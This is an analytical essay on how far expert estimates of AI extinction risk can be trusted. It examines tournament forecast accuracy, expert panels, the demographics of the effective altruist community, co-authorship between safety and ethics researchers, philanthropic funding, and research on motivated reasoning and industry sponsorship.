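Participants had learned little from their opponents but expected to learn from their peers. The two are compatible, because participants already knew that their opponents disagreed with them, whereas a colleague changing sides would be new information.

Participants who treat their peers' changes of mind as evidence can still give them too much weight. If ten colleagues change their minds after the same experiment, their shift should count as only one piece of evidence. A researcher could test for deference by asking participants how much they would change their own views if their peers changed their minds for reasons the participants already knew and had rejected. Any change would be hard to attribute to new information.

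### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the predictions. Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

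Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the experts came closer. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
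| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each question, the experts had given the true outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. All four questions depended on how quickly language models would improve, so it is safer to count them as little more than one question and favour the experts by a factor of about 3, rather than the factor of about 65 that comes from multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent. A factor of 3 is still more than the factor of 1.1 by which a decade without catastrophe would favour a sceptic who put the risk at 1% over a specialist who put it at 10%. But it is a reason to favour the experts only on how fast AI improves.

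The climate questions suggest another reason for caution, which is that some of the AI experts' success may have been luck. The climate experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. A general tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field would produce the same pattern.

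The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. Neither the worried participants nor the sceptics scored worse than the other group, as one would be expected to if the worried were simply gullible or the sceptics were slow to notice change. But 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. Individually, participants also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

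These results make it hard to dismiss either side as bad forecasters in general. But scores on two-year questions can't detect a bias that affects only long-range forecasts about AI, where nobody gets feedback. Karger and colleagues suspect this kind of bias.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.09. Bostrom is a prominent writer on AI risk, so some sceptics may not accept his judgement. Other questions, on research spending and the share of people in the labour force, don't depend on anyone's opinion.

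The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from those who forecast badly. They may not clearly show whether the tournament's most worried or least worried participants were more accurate, because the two groups largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. Even if one group is right about AI in 2030, the institute considers it an open question how far to trust that group about 2100.

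### A broader panel

The tournament's experts were volunteers interested in catastrophe. Since June 2025 the institute has run a larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which chooses experts mainly for their professional standing. It sends monthly questions to 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The policy group includes staff from Epoch AI and GovAI, which have links with the AI safety field, but also from the Brookings Institution and AI Now, a critic of the industry. Experts can still decline to join, but because the panel covers AI in general, fear of extinction is less likely to affect who joins.

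In the first three rounds, published in late 2025, the four kinds of expert made very similar predictions about AI progress. The institute compared each pair of groups on each question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance would produce about 20 if the comparisons were independent. So there was little sign that people who earn their living from AI expect faster progress than economists do. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, and a difference confined to those 20 could be too diluted to detect in the industry average.

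The heads of those companies predicted considerably faster progress than the panel's median expert. In January 2025, for example, Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Executives have products to sell, but they also see results that outsiders don't, so the difference alone doesn't show that their interests shaped their forecasts.

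Superforecasters were closer to the experts than the tournament results suggested. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. They predicted less progress in 26% and more in 4%. One of the larger differences was about self-driving cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. The public usually predicted less progress than the experts did.

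The institute described three futures for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that each best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these shares as probabilities but corrected the wording after readers objected. The two differ because an expert could be certain that a quarter of her colleagues will choose the rapid future and still think it has almost no chance of occurring.

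The first three rounds covered AI's abilities, its use in science and its spread through society. The institute planned a later round on AI safety, and it usually studies catastrophic risks in separate projects with experts on each risk. The early results therefore can't show whether a broader sample of AI experts would put the chance of extinction closer to 3% or to 0.38%.

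## How alike the specialists are, and who pays them

Surveys show fairly clearly that effective altruists are mostly young, white, male, well educated and left of centre. Critics such as Cremer and Kemp suspect that a field of people with similar training and values will also make the same mistakes. The similarity matters to estimates of AI risk only if the shared traits affect people's conclusions. The little evidence on this suggests that sex and age affect those conclusions much less than how deeply someone is involved in the movement.

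### Effective altruists and rationalists in numbers

In 2024, 2,078 people answered the EA movement's regular survey. Their median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014.

| Respondents to the 2024 survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Men | 68.8% |
| Women | 26.3% |
| White | 75% |
| Left or centre left | 70% |
| Centre | 11.9% |
| Libertarian | 7.3% |
| Right or centre right | 4.5% |
| Vegan or vegetarian | 45.8% |
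| Attended one of the world's top 25 universities (of those who named a university) | about 30% |

Diet is the closest thing to a measure of moral belief in these figures. Nearly half of the respondents avoid meat, a larger share than in the general population. Rethink Charity reported in 2019 that 86% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, and later rounds of the survey up to 2022 found little change.

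Rationalists are about as young as effective altruists but differ from them in their politics. *2022 Survey Results*, a report on LessWrong's own survey, gives a median age of 28 for 186 people. In the 2023 round, 32% of respondents called themselves liberals, 25% libertarians and 22% social democrats. Libertarians were more than three times as common as among effective altruists, although the two surveys offered different answer options. Since both communities take AI risk seriously, politics is unlikely to be the main source of their concern.

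It isn't obvious who counts as a rationalist. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* uses readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten as a rough stand-in for the community. Their mean age in 2025 was 37.6, about seven years above the mean in the 2022 LessWrong survey but well below the American sample's 50.0. The number of respondents to the LessWrong survey also varies widely, from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022.

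Nobody knows the true composition of the EA movement either, so analysts can't check whether the survey represents it. They suspect that less committed members are less likely to reply. Neither community is the same as the field of AI risk. Only 18.5% of the EA respondents named research, on any subject, as their main way of having an impact, and many AI risk specialists belong to neither community.

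The organisers of the EA survey can follow some respondents over time, which isn't possible in most surveys of opinion about AI. After the 2024 results came out, a reader noticed that the number of respondents had fallen by about 40% since 2022 and suggested that left-wing members had quit over recent scandals. When the survey team looked for the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data, 75% of those who had been left of centre were missing, as were 85% of the 79 who had been right of centre. If either side was leaving faster, it was the right, but the difference is only just larger than chance would usually produce, and some of the missing people may have skipped the survey or used another email address.

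The same records could show whether people who doubt that AI is dangerous drop out faster than people who believe it is, which matters far more here than whether conservatives drop out faster.

### Whether likeness means shared error

Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at the EA organisation Rethink Priorities, pointed out in 2021 that a group's unusual membership need not lead to unusual mistakes. If almost every leader of an EA organisation had the same astrological sign, he wrote, nobody should conclude that their priorities were biased, because birthdays have no known effect on which causes people favour. One of his reviewers added that if all the leaders had red hair, the hair itself would not bias them, but it might be a sign that they had all come from one social circle, which could have given them the same opinions.

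Sex, age and ethnicity have some connection with which causes effective altruists favour. In the 2022 responses on causes reported in *EA Survey*, men, white people, younger people and more involved members were more likely to put longtermist causes, which include AI risk, ahead of causes that help people alive now. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that by 2024 involvement in the movement was by far the strongest predictor of people's priorities, and demographic traits played a limited role.

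A surplus of men can't account for much of the specialists' concern. Suppose a community is 70% male, and that the men put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 28% on average and the women at 18%. The community's average is 25%. If it recruited more women with the same average view until it had equal numbers of men and women, the community's average would fall to 23%. Even if every woman put the risk at zero and the men averaged 36%, equal numbers would only lower the community's average from 25% to 18%. Most of the gap between the summit guests' median of 25% and AI researchers' 5% would therefore have to come from something else.

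The calculation assumes that new female members would think like the existing ones. They might not, since women who disagreed with the men may have been the first to leave. A male-dominated group could also develop habits of argument that affect everyone in it, and comparing its men with its women wouldn't reveal this. But a critic who believes this needs evidence of those habits beyond the sex ratio.

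A more diverse field would not necessarily be less worried. Researchers educated in Asia gave higher estimates than their Western colleagues in AI Impacts' survey, so recruiting more people from Asia might raise the field's average.

Involvement is harder to interpret than sex or age because it includes several things. Deeply involved members have usually read more of the arguments, have more friends who accept them, and may work for an organisation that depends on them. They were also probably more sympathetic to begin with. The EA survey could help separate these explanations by comparing the same people's answers before and after they became deeply involved, although about three-quarters of respondents drop out between rounds.

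Another contributor to the discussion of Zhang's argument described how a group could look unanimous. He imagined meeting a newcomer who seemed too sure about a question he found confusing, and dismissing the newcomer as naive. If he did this every time, he would soon find that all the sensible people he knew were confused by the question too. Similarly, a specialist who treats low estimates of AI risk as a sign that someone hasn't understood the problem would conclude that everyone who understands it is worried.

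Specialists can share a bias even though, as they point out, they disagree with each other a great deal. If a common assumption had doubled every summit guest's estimate, the middle half of the estimates would have run from 7% to 25% without it, instead of from 14% to 50%, and the guests would have disagreed just as much.

Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is about values, which the specialists' similarity affects more directly. If nearly everyone in a field counts the loss of all future generations as well as the people who would die, their agreement that AI should come before poverty or discrimination is weak evidence of what other people would choose given the same facts. This objection applies even if the specialists' estimate of the risk is right.

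### Who writes papers with whom

A group's contacts are another possible source of shared error, and researchers can measure some of these contacts. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked at how often people who study AI safety write papers with people who study AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance technology". A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

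Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by the search terms it matched. They found that 2,874 papers matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. They labelled authors the same way, using all their papers together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships joined people from the same side. Roytburg and Miller call this evidence of a "schism" between the two fields.

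If people in two groups of similar size picked their co-authors at random, they would stay within their own group about half the time. The 83.1% figure is higher partly because of how the method labels authors. Suppose two authors have each written two papers, including a joint one on how to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. The joint paper creates the tie between them and also supplies half the material for each of their labels, so they will often get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested whether their result could be due to chance by shuffling the labels among the authors, which removes this built-in agreement. The real network would therefore have a larger share of ties within groups than the shuffled ones even if researchers paid no attention to the divide.

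The 83.1% also depends on how authors who had written on both subjects ("mixed authors") were counted, because they made up 51% of the total. Under Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together. Every paper in the collection matched at least one safety or ethics term, so a joint paper would have made one of them a mixed author. All collaboration between the fields therefore involved mixed authors. The figures for each side (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) combine to exactly 83.1% if there were only two groups, which suggests that each mixed author was assigned to one side or the other. If so, many of the collaborations within a side involved someone who had also published on the other subject.

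Roytburg and Miller found a smaller gap with their other measures. They counted how many pairs of authors were connected by five or fewer co-author links.

| Pairs of authors | Connected within five steps | Connected within seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the labels had been shuffled, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would have been connected within five steps, so there is some separation between the two sides. Yet an ethics author was slightly more likely to be connected with a safety author than with another ethics author. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs on the same side was no longer statistically significant.

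Roytburg and Miller also stress that the link between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence comes from the way a few prolific authors connect everyone else in academic networks, and little comes from any dispute between the two fields.

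A study of co-authorship can't show that either group ignores the other's work, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, since people read and argue with papers by strangers. People who study different things seldom need to write papers together, so it would help to compare the divide with the one between two neighbouring fields where nobody suspects ideology, such as computer vision and language processing.

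Specialists also reply that the field no longer consists mainly of effective altruists and rationalists. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had published only on the safety side. In the 2024 EA survey, about 380 respondents named research as their main career strategy, including people who study animal welfare or poverty. Even if the survey had reached only one in ten EA researchers, and every EA researcher worked on AI safety, they would make up less than half of those 9,634 authors.

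But most of those authors are probably not AI risk specialists. The list of safety terms included "explainability", "prompt injection" and "testing", and an engineer can work on any of these without thinking about extinction. Newcomers to safety research make the field's technical results less dependent on one community, but they add little independent support for the high estimates unless they have examined the case for expecting catastrophe themselves.

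### One main donor

The people who study a subject can also become alike because the same donor chose them. In 2021 Zhang suggested that independent reviewers assess more than a dozen leading EA organisations. He deliberately left out Open Philanthropy, the AI risk field's main funder, because he thought almost every organisation and researcher in EA depended too heavily on its money for an independent assessment to be realistic. This was his impression of EA as a whole, not a measurement, but he worked for one of those organisations and was presumably in a good position to judge.

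A donor can slant a field without asking anyone to change a conclusion. Zhang compares this to anonymous political donations. Even if no politician does anything improper, the candidates whose opinions donors like will be heard more. Suppose 100 equally able researchers apply for grants, and half put the risk of catastrophe at 8% and half at 2%. The donor finds the worried applicants a little more convincing and funds 40 of them, along with 10 of the others. The average estimate is 5% among all applicants, but 6.8% among those funded to work in the field.

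A second donor of the same size with the opposite preference would fund everyone else and restore the average to 5%. If the second donor could afford only five grants and gave four to unworried applicants, the average would fall only to 6.5%. If it shared the first donor's preference, the field would look more independent but be no more balanced. So the main donor's share of the budget matters less than whether anyone with a different opinion is also funding the field.

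Relying on one donor can make a field more honest in some respects, because the donor wants to know whether the projects it funds work. In 2018, 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, reviewed its own achievements. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then questioned some of the people whose career changes it had counted among its best results. When she asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, some gave it much less credit than it had given itself. Zhang also mentions a careful and fairly sceptical analysis of lab-grown meat that Open Philanthropy paid for. These checks tested whether particular projects worked, and a donor could be strict about that without ever questioning its reasons for choosing the cause. However, Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 debate between AI sceptics and concerned experts.

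One person who assessed AI grants replied to Zhang that his analyses rarely supported spending the money, because whenever he looked into a proposal for reducing AI risk, he concluded that it was almost as likely to do harm as good. This counts against the idea that grantmakers approve whatever suits their beliefs. But he also said that because of these doubts he ended up mostly funding research and efforts to bring talented people into the field, so his doubts still led to more AI risk specialists.

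### Motivated reasoning among effective altruists

Zhang's remarks on donors were part of a longer argument that motivated reasoning is probably common in EA. He considers himself a member of the movement and agrees with much of what it does. He worried mainly about small distortions that nobody notices, and illustrated them with the story of a consultant who had worked for a medical device company in the 1990s. The company never pressured him, but it paid well and provided good dinners and travel. About a decade later, the consultant reread his study of the device and saw that he had shaded almost every choice slightly in its favour. Each choice was reasonable by itself, so the journal's reviewers had noticed nothing.

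Small distortions compound quickly when an analyst multiplies them. Ten choices that each raise the result by 10% make it 2.6 times too high. Estimates of AI risk are often made this way, because the case for catastrophe has several steps and some people give each step a probability and multiply. If the right probability for each of four steps is 50%, the answer is 6%. A reader wouldn't find 40% or 60% outrageous for any single step, but someone inclined to worry who says 60% each time gets 13%, and someone inclined to reassure who says 40% gets under 3%.

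The second part of Zhang's argument is that people's choice of jobs affects which opinions others hear. A friend who traded cryptocurrency told him that most new companies in that business make sense only if bitcoin's price rises at least fivefold. The people who work in them are therefore optimists, even if everyone formed their opinion honestly. Zhang thought EA organisations were similar, because people who doubt the value of their work don't take the jobs, and staff then write most of the well-known arguments for its value.

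Zhang also thought that EA had features that make motivated reasoning more likely. Members often have strong moral reasons to prefer one answer before they start, and they seldom find out whether they were right. AI risk fits this description better than most EA causes. A charity that distributes bed nets, for example, can check its results by counting malaria cases. Zhang admitted that his list left out features that favour EA, such as open and vigorous debate. After thinking for 10 to 20 minutes, he still believed that the balance was unfavourable.

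His examples come mostly from attempts to measure how much good an organisation does. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, had calculated the value of future donations with a discount rate of 3.5% a year, while other EA organisations at the time used roughly 10 to 20%. A donation of $100 in ten years is worth $71 today at 3.5% but $39 at 10%, so the low rate made the pledges look much more valuable. Critics of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, found that its errors tended to make those charities look better. An outside reviewer who rechecked the figures of ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, also arrived at a lower estimate of its value.

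Zhang said that the evidence he had seen was what one would expect if EA were full of motivated reasoning, which he noted was a much weaker claim than saying that it is. He had not gathered a representative sample of analyses, and he was looking for examples that fitted his theory. To learn how common motivated reasoning is, one would also need to know how likely the same evidence would be without it.

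Suppose ten charities are equally good, and honest analysts overrate five and underrate the other five by chance. Donors take an interest in the five that look best. When someone checks those five more carefully, all their ratings fall, although nobody wanted a particular answer. The ratings could also fall because analysts had inflated all ten, and an auditor could test for this by rechecking the charities that had looked worst. Those ratings should rise on average if the errors were random, but many would fall if analysts had inflated everything.

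Some cases don't fit Zhang's theory. One reader mentioned the Center for Applied Rationality, which in 2012 was teaching effective altruists to reason with probabilities. Its staff saw that this was having little effect and eventually dropped large parts of the curriculum. The ALLFED reviewer said he had still found the group's impact fairly large, and thought it had attracted criticism because it was unusually open about its figures. He was also amused that Zhang had called his review "moderately rigorous" when he had called it shallow. The slip was minor, but it strengthened Zhang's argument, so it is a fair example of what Zhang was warning about.

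None of Zhang's examples concerns the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Zhang said he knew of few numerical analyses in longtermist work, and considered this a fault because vague arguments are harder to check. His essay therefore gives a good reason to expect motivated reasoning among AI risk specialists, but only indirect evidence that it has affected their estimates.

Effective altruists received the essay warmly, and many of them would cite this as evidence that the movement welcomes criticism. One reader, who was less sure, noticed that he wanted to upvote any substantive critical comment, and suspected that this was partly because effective altruists are proud of criticising themselves. He wondered whether they would have been as generous to an outsider who made the same points more harshly and without declaring general agreement with EA.

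A year later Zhang concluded that the essay had probably not been worth the time it took to write and read. He couldn't identify one important decision it had changed. Another member replied that it had been cited in 11 later posts and might have had many small effects that Zhang would never hear about. Zhang also accepted a private criticism that he had treated effective altruists as a single group when a small core makes most of the important research and funding decisions. Very few of the errors he had collected came from that core, whose reasoning was mostly private and so harder to criticise.

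## Experiments on motivated reasoning and studies of funded research

The consultant in Zhang's story believed his own analysis when he wrote it. Psychologists can test whether people in his position usually do by giving volunteers a stake in a question and seeing how it affects their answers. Other researchers compare published studies by who paid for them. The strongest evidence of both kinds comes from outside AI. Studies of AI research itself mostly measure how much industry money there is, and provide little evidence on whether it changes anyone's conclusions.

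### How people reach the conclusion they want

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two aims a person can have when thinking about a question. People who want to be accurate use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer tend to use the methods most likely to produce it. Suppose two researchers read that a new AI model has passed a safety test. One is pleased and moves on. The other, whose next grant is for work on that model's dangers, rereads the methods section and notices that the test was only in English. The flaw is real, but she wouldn't have looked for it if the model had failed.

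According to Kunda, people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a seemingly reasonable case for it. Vague questions should therefore leave more room for bias than precise ones. An engineer at an AI company can't easily convince himself that a model passed a test it failed. But he can find plausible reasons for putting the chance of extinction at 1%, and a risk specialist can find equally plausible ones for 20%.

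Someone whose opinion suits her interests may have chosen her job to fit the opinion. Experimenters can rule this out by assigning the interests. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews mock negotiations in which some participants played the plaintiff and others the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides had the same facts, but the plaintiffs expected the court to award more than the defendants did. The larger this gap, the less likely the two sides were to settle, and measures that reduced the bias also reduced failed negotiations. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the gap to each side evaluating the information selectively.

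Self-selection can't explain this result, because the participants had not chosen their sides. Playing a part in a mock lawsuit was enough to change how they read the case. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study that found the same bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. That evidence is weaker, since people bargaining for money may say things they don't believe.

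*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examined whether people with conflicts of interest believe what they say. The researchers compared participants' public statements with their private judgements, some of which they made with clear incentives to be objective. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both, and the two were consistent, so Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments. If staff at AI developers are similar, making a survey anonymous won't remove the effect of their employers' interests, because they will sincerely report biased opinions.

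Three of the same researchers had earlier worked with Philip Tetlock, whose institute later ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on a theory about American auditors. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) tried to explain why professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. Auditors resemble an AI developer's safety staff in that both depend on payment from the company they are supposed to check.

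### Whether expertise protects

Experts also seem prone to motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan explains that people's wishes can influence slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. He adds that some researchers have found expert scientists judging evidence by whether they liked the conclusion.

George Loewenstein, who co-wrote the work on negotiations, later helped study how doctors judge rules on conflicts of interest. He had heard objections to a hospital's new policy and wondered whether they would seem as ridiculous if they were about another field. According to Carnegie Mellon University, his team found motivated bias in the doctors' judgments and a similar but stronger pattern among financial planners. Both groups presumably understood their own professions well, but they also had something to lose from the rules.

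Statistical skill could increase a specialist's bias or reduce it. If motivated reasoners are limited by the case they can build, as Kunda argued, someone good at statistics can build a stronger case for the conclusion she wants. She is also better at catching her own mistakes. The second effect probably matters more when someone will eventually check the answer, which is a reason to trust a specialist's forecast of next year's AI test scores more than her forecast of extinction.

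### What sponsors do to published findings

Medicine offers the best evidence on sponsorship, because many groups with different funding test similar products. The 2017 edition of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to TranspariMED's (2017) summary, drug companies' studies routinely reported more benefit and less harm.

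The difference may be partly because companies sponsored better products, as in Goldman's example of cancer drugs. Its size is also uncertain. Cochrane Primary Care's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that nineteen of the papers compared the size of treatment effects, but presented their data too differently to combine.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that the standard tools for assessing bias did not explain the difference between sponsored and other studies. A careful reader could therefore check each study, find nothing wrong, and still get a misleading impression from all of them together. The journal's reviewers had the same difficulty with the consultant's study of the medical device.

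The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research that found studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely as studies with no industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

Review articles provide a different test because they summarise much the same research. In 1998 Barnes and Bero published an article on why reviews of the health effects of passive smoking reached different conclusions. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that research with ties to an industry leans towards the results the industry prefers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists with tobacco funding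 were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. These reviews are a useful comparison for AI risk because much of the writing on AI risk also weighs other people's results and arguments, and an author doing that has many chances to be a little too strict with one side.

### How money reaches the findings

A sponsor can protect itself without faking anything, for example by paying for research on questions whose answers can't hurt it. In 1986 the American tobacco industry's research council boasted that it had spent over $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that most of the council's money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The industry also looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. Much of this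 research was good science, but it kept scientists busy with questions other than the harms of tobacco.

Sponsors and researchers can also choose what to measure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticise a study by Twitter (now X) of whether users' fact-checking notes reduced the spread of misinformation. The study measured engagement with a post only after the note appeared, when most of the sharing was over. Suppose people share a post 800 times before it gets a note and would share it another 200 times without one, but the note cuts those 200 shares to 100. The note has halved the sharing that the study measures but prevented only a tenth of the total.

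Researchers also choose the standard of proof. Meta's researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Studies of the 2020 American election that Meta took part in were stricter about possible harms. In one, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 1.5% of the time if leaving had no effect. Correcting for testing many outcomes at once raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study. Such corrections are good practice, so any fault was in the looser treatment of the benefits.

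Selective publication can mislead even when every study is sound. Suppose a company runs ten studies of a product that has no effect. By chance, five make it look slightly helpful and five slightly harmful. If the company publishes only the five favorable ones, an outsider who reads all the published studies will conclude that the product works.

Finally, a sponsor can choose researchers who already hold convenient opinions and then leave them alone. A philanthropic donor can slant a field in the same way, as the example of the 100 grant applicants showed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that the effect can grow over time, because funding helps researchers publish, and publications help them gain senior positions from which they influence others.

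### Industry money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from any of 14 large technology companies during their careers.

| Professors | Had direct funding | Had none | Unknown | Funded share of known cases |
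|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Work on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Published on the ethics of AI | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The 58% figure for professors who had published on AI ethics leaves out a third of them. Among all 49, the share could be from 39% to 71%. It is probably below 58%, because a single listed grant is enough to establish that a professor took company money, but ruling it out requires a fairly complete CV. The ethics researchers were no more likely to have company funding than other AI researchers, so this comparison gives no sign that companies singled them out. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support during graduate studies, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers whose history they could determine had some financial tie.

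Abdalla and Abdalla rely on studies from other fields for the claim that money distorts research. They did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. They admit that the analogy with tobacco is imperfect, and that they chose it partly to use readers' negative gut reaction to tobacco money. That may make the paper more persuasive, but it adds no evidence about AI. They point out that lawsuits revealed the tobacco companies' intentions, and that nobody has comparable documents from technology companies.

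Larger studies have counted ties to industry in published papers. Bosten and Kleinberg found that about 28% of 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, had at least one author who worked for a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) instead counted papers that acknowledged industry funding, which were about 10% of those at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. This figure is lower partly because company employees have little reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder.

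Company-funded papers were also cited more, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. One reason is that companies release software and data that other researchers use and cite. The full title of the paper by Gnewuch and colleagues also claims that company-funded research is more insular, but their results don't clearly support this. Company-funded papers cited each other more than other papers cited them, but this tendency to cite within the group was even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones.

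The topics researchers choose bear more directly on bias. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five developers and six American universities, crediting each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. The developers produced the equivalent of 8 papers on misinformation and similar abuses, but would have produced about 23 at the universities' rate. However, they wrote about AI's factual and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, and 16% of their papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

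Strauss and colleagues think that developers neglect the harms of AI products already in use and concentrate on aligning and testing models before release. They blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, meaning worry about existential risk. These explanations involve different biases in different people, but both would lead to much the same choice of topics, so counting papers can't distinguish between them. The counts are evidence against a simple theory in which developers steer research away from the dangers that specialists fear, since keeping a model under human control is among the subjects developers publish on most. However, work on alignment also makes a model more useful to customers, and publishing on a danger doesn't show that a company has reported everything it found.

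In the most thorough study of undisclosed ties, Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors' recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. They judged that 42% of the 227 papers declaring no competing interests had ties that the journals' rules required authors to disclose.

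The ties were often slight. A paper counted as having ties if even one author had written a paper with a company's employee within the past few years. Only 21% of the individual authors had any tie. But some of the people who decide what gets published had ties too. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with recent industry ties, and none of the published papers mentioned those ties.

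Papers about how users share misinformation were especially likely to have industry ties, while papers about the dynamics of the platforms themselves were especially unlikely to. One would expect this if companies were directing attention away from their products and towards their users. Companies could also be funding people who already had those interests, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether researchers with industry ties reached more favourable conclusions on the same question. They disclosed ties of their own, including Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong.

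### What carries over to AI risk

Motivated reasoning probably affects AI risk specialists and developers' staff too, since ordinary people showed it after merely playing a part in a mock lawsuit. The direction of any bias is harder to predict, especially for safety researchers employed by developers, who have interests on both sides.

The size of the effect in medicine can't be applied to AI risk research. Researchers could measure it in medicine because companies and others had run many similar studies, which recorded whether patients recovered. If a company's trials exaggerate a drug's benefits, better trials can show it. Some AI research can be checked in the same way. When a developer claims that its model refuses to help with weapons, outsiders with access to the model can test that claim. Forecasts of extinction can't yet be checked against outcomes, so a sponsor's influence on them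 could go unnoticed for decades.

Most of these studies also compare industry-funded research with all other research, and so treat other funding as neutral. That would be a mistake in AI risk research, where the main donor is a philanthropic organisation that considers the danger serious. A comparison of industry-funded and non-profit research could find a large difference without showing which side was biased.

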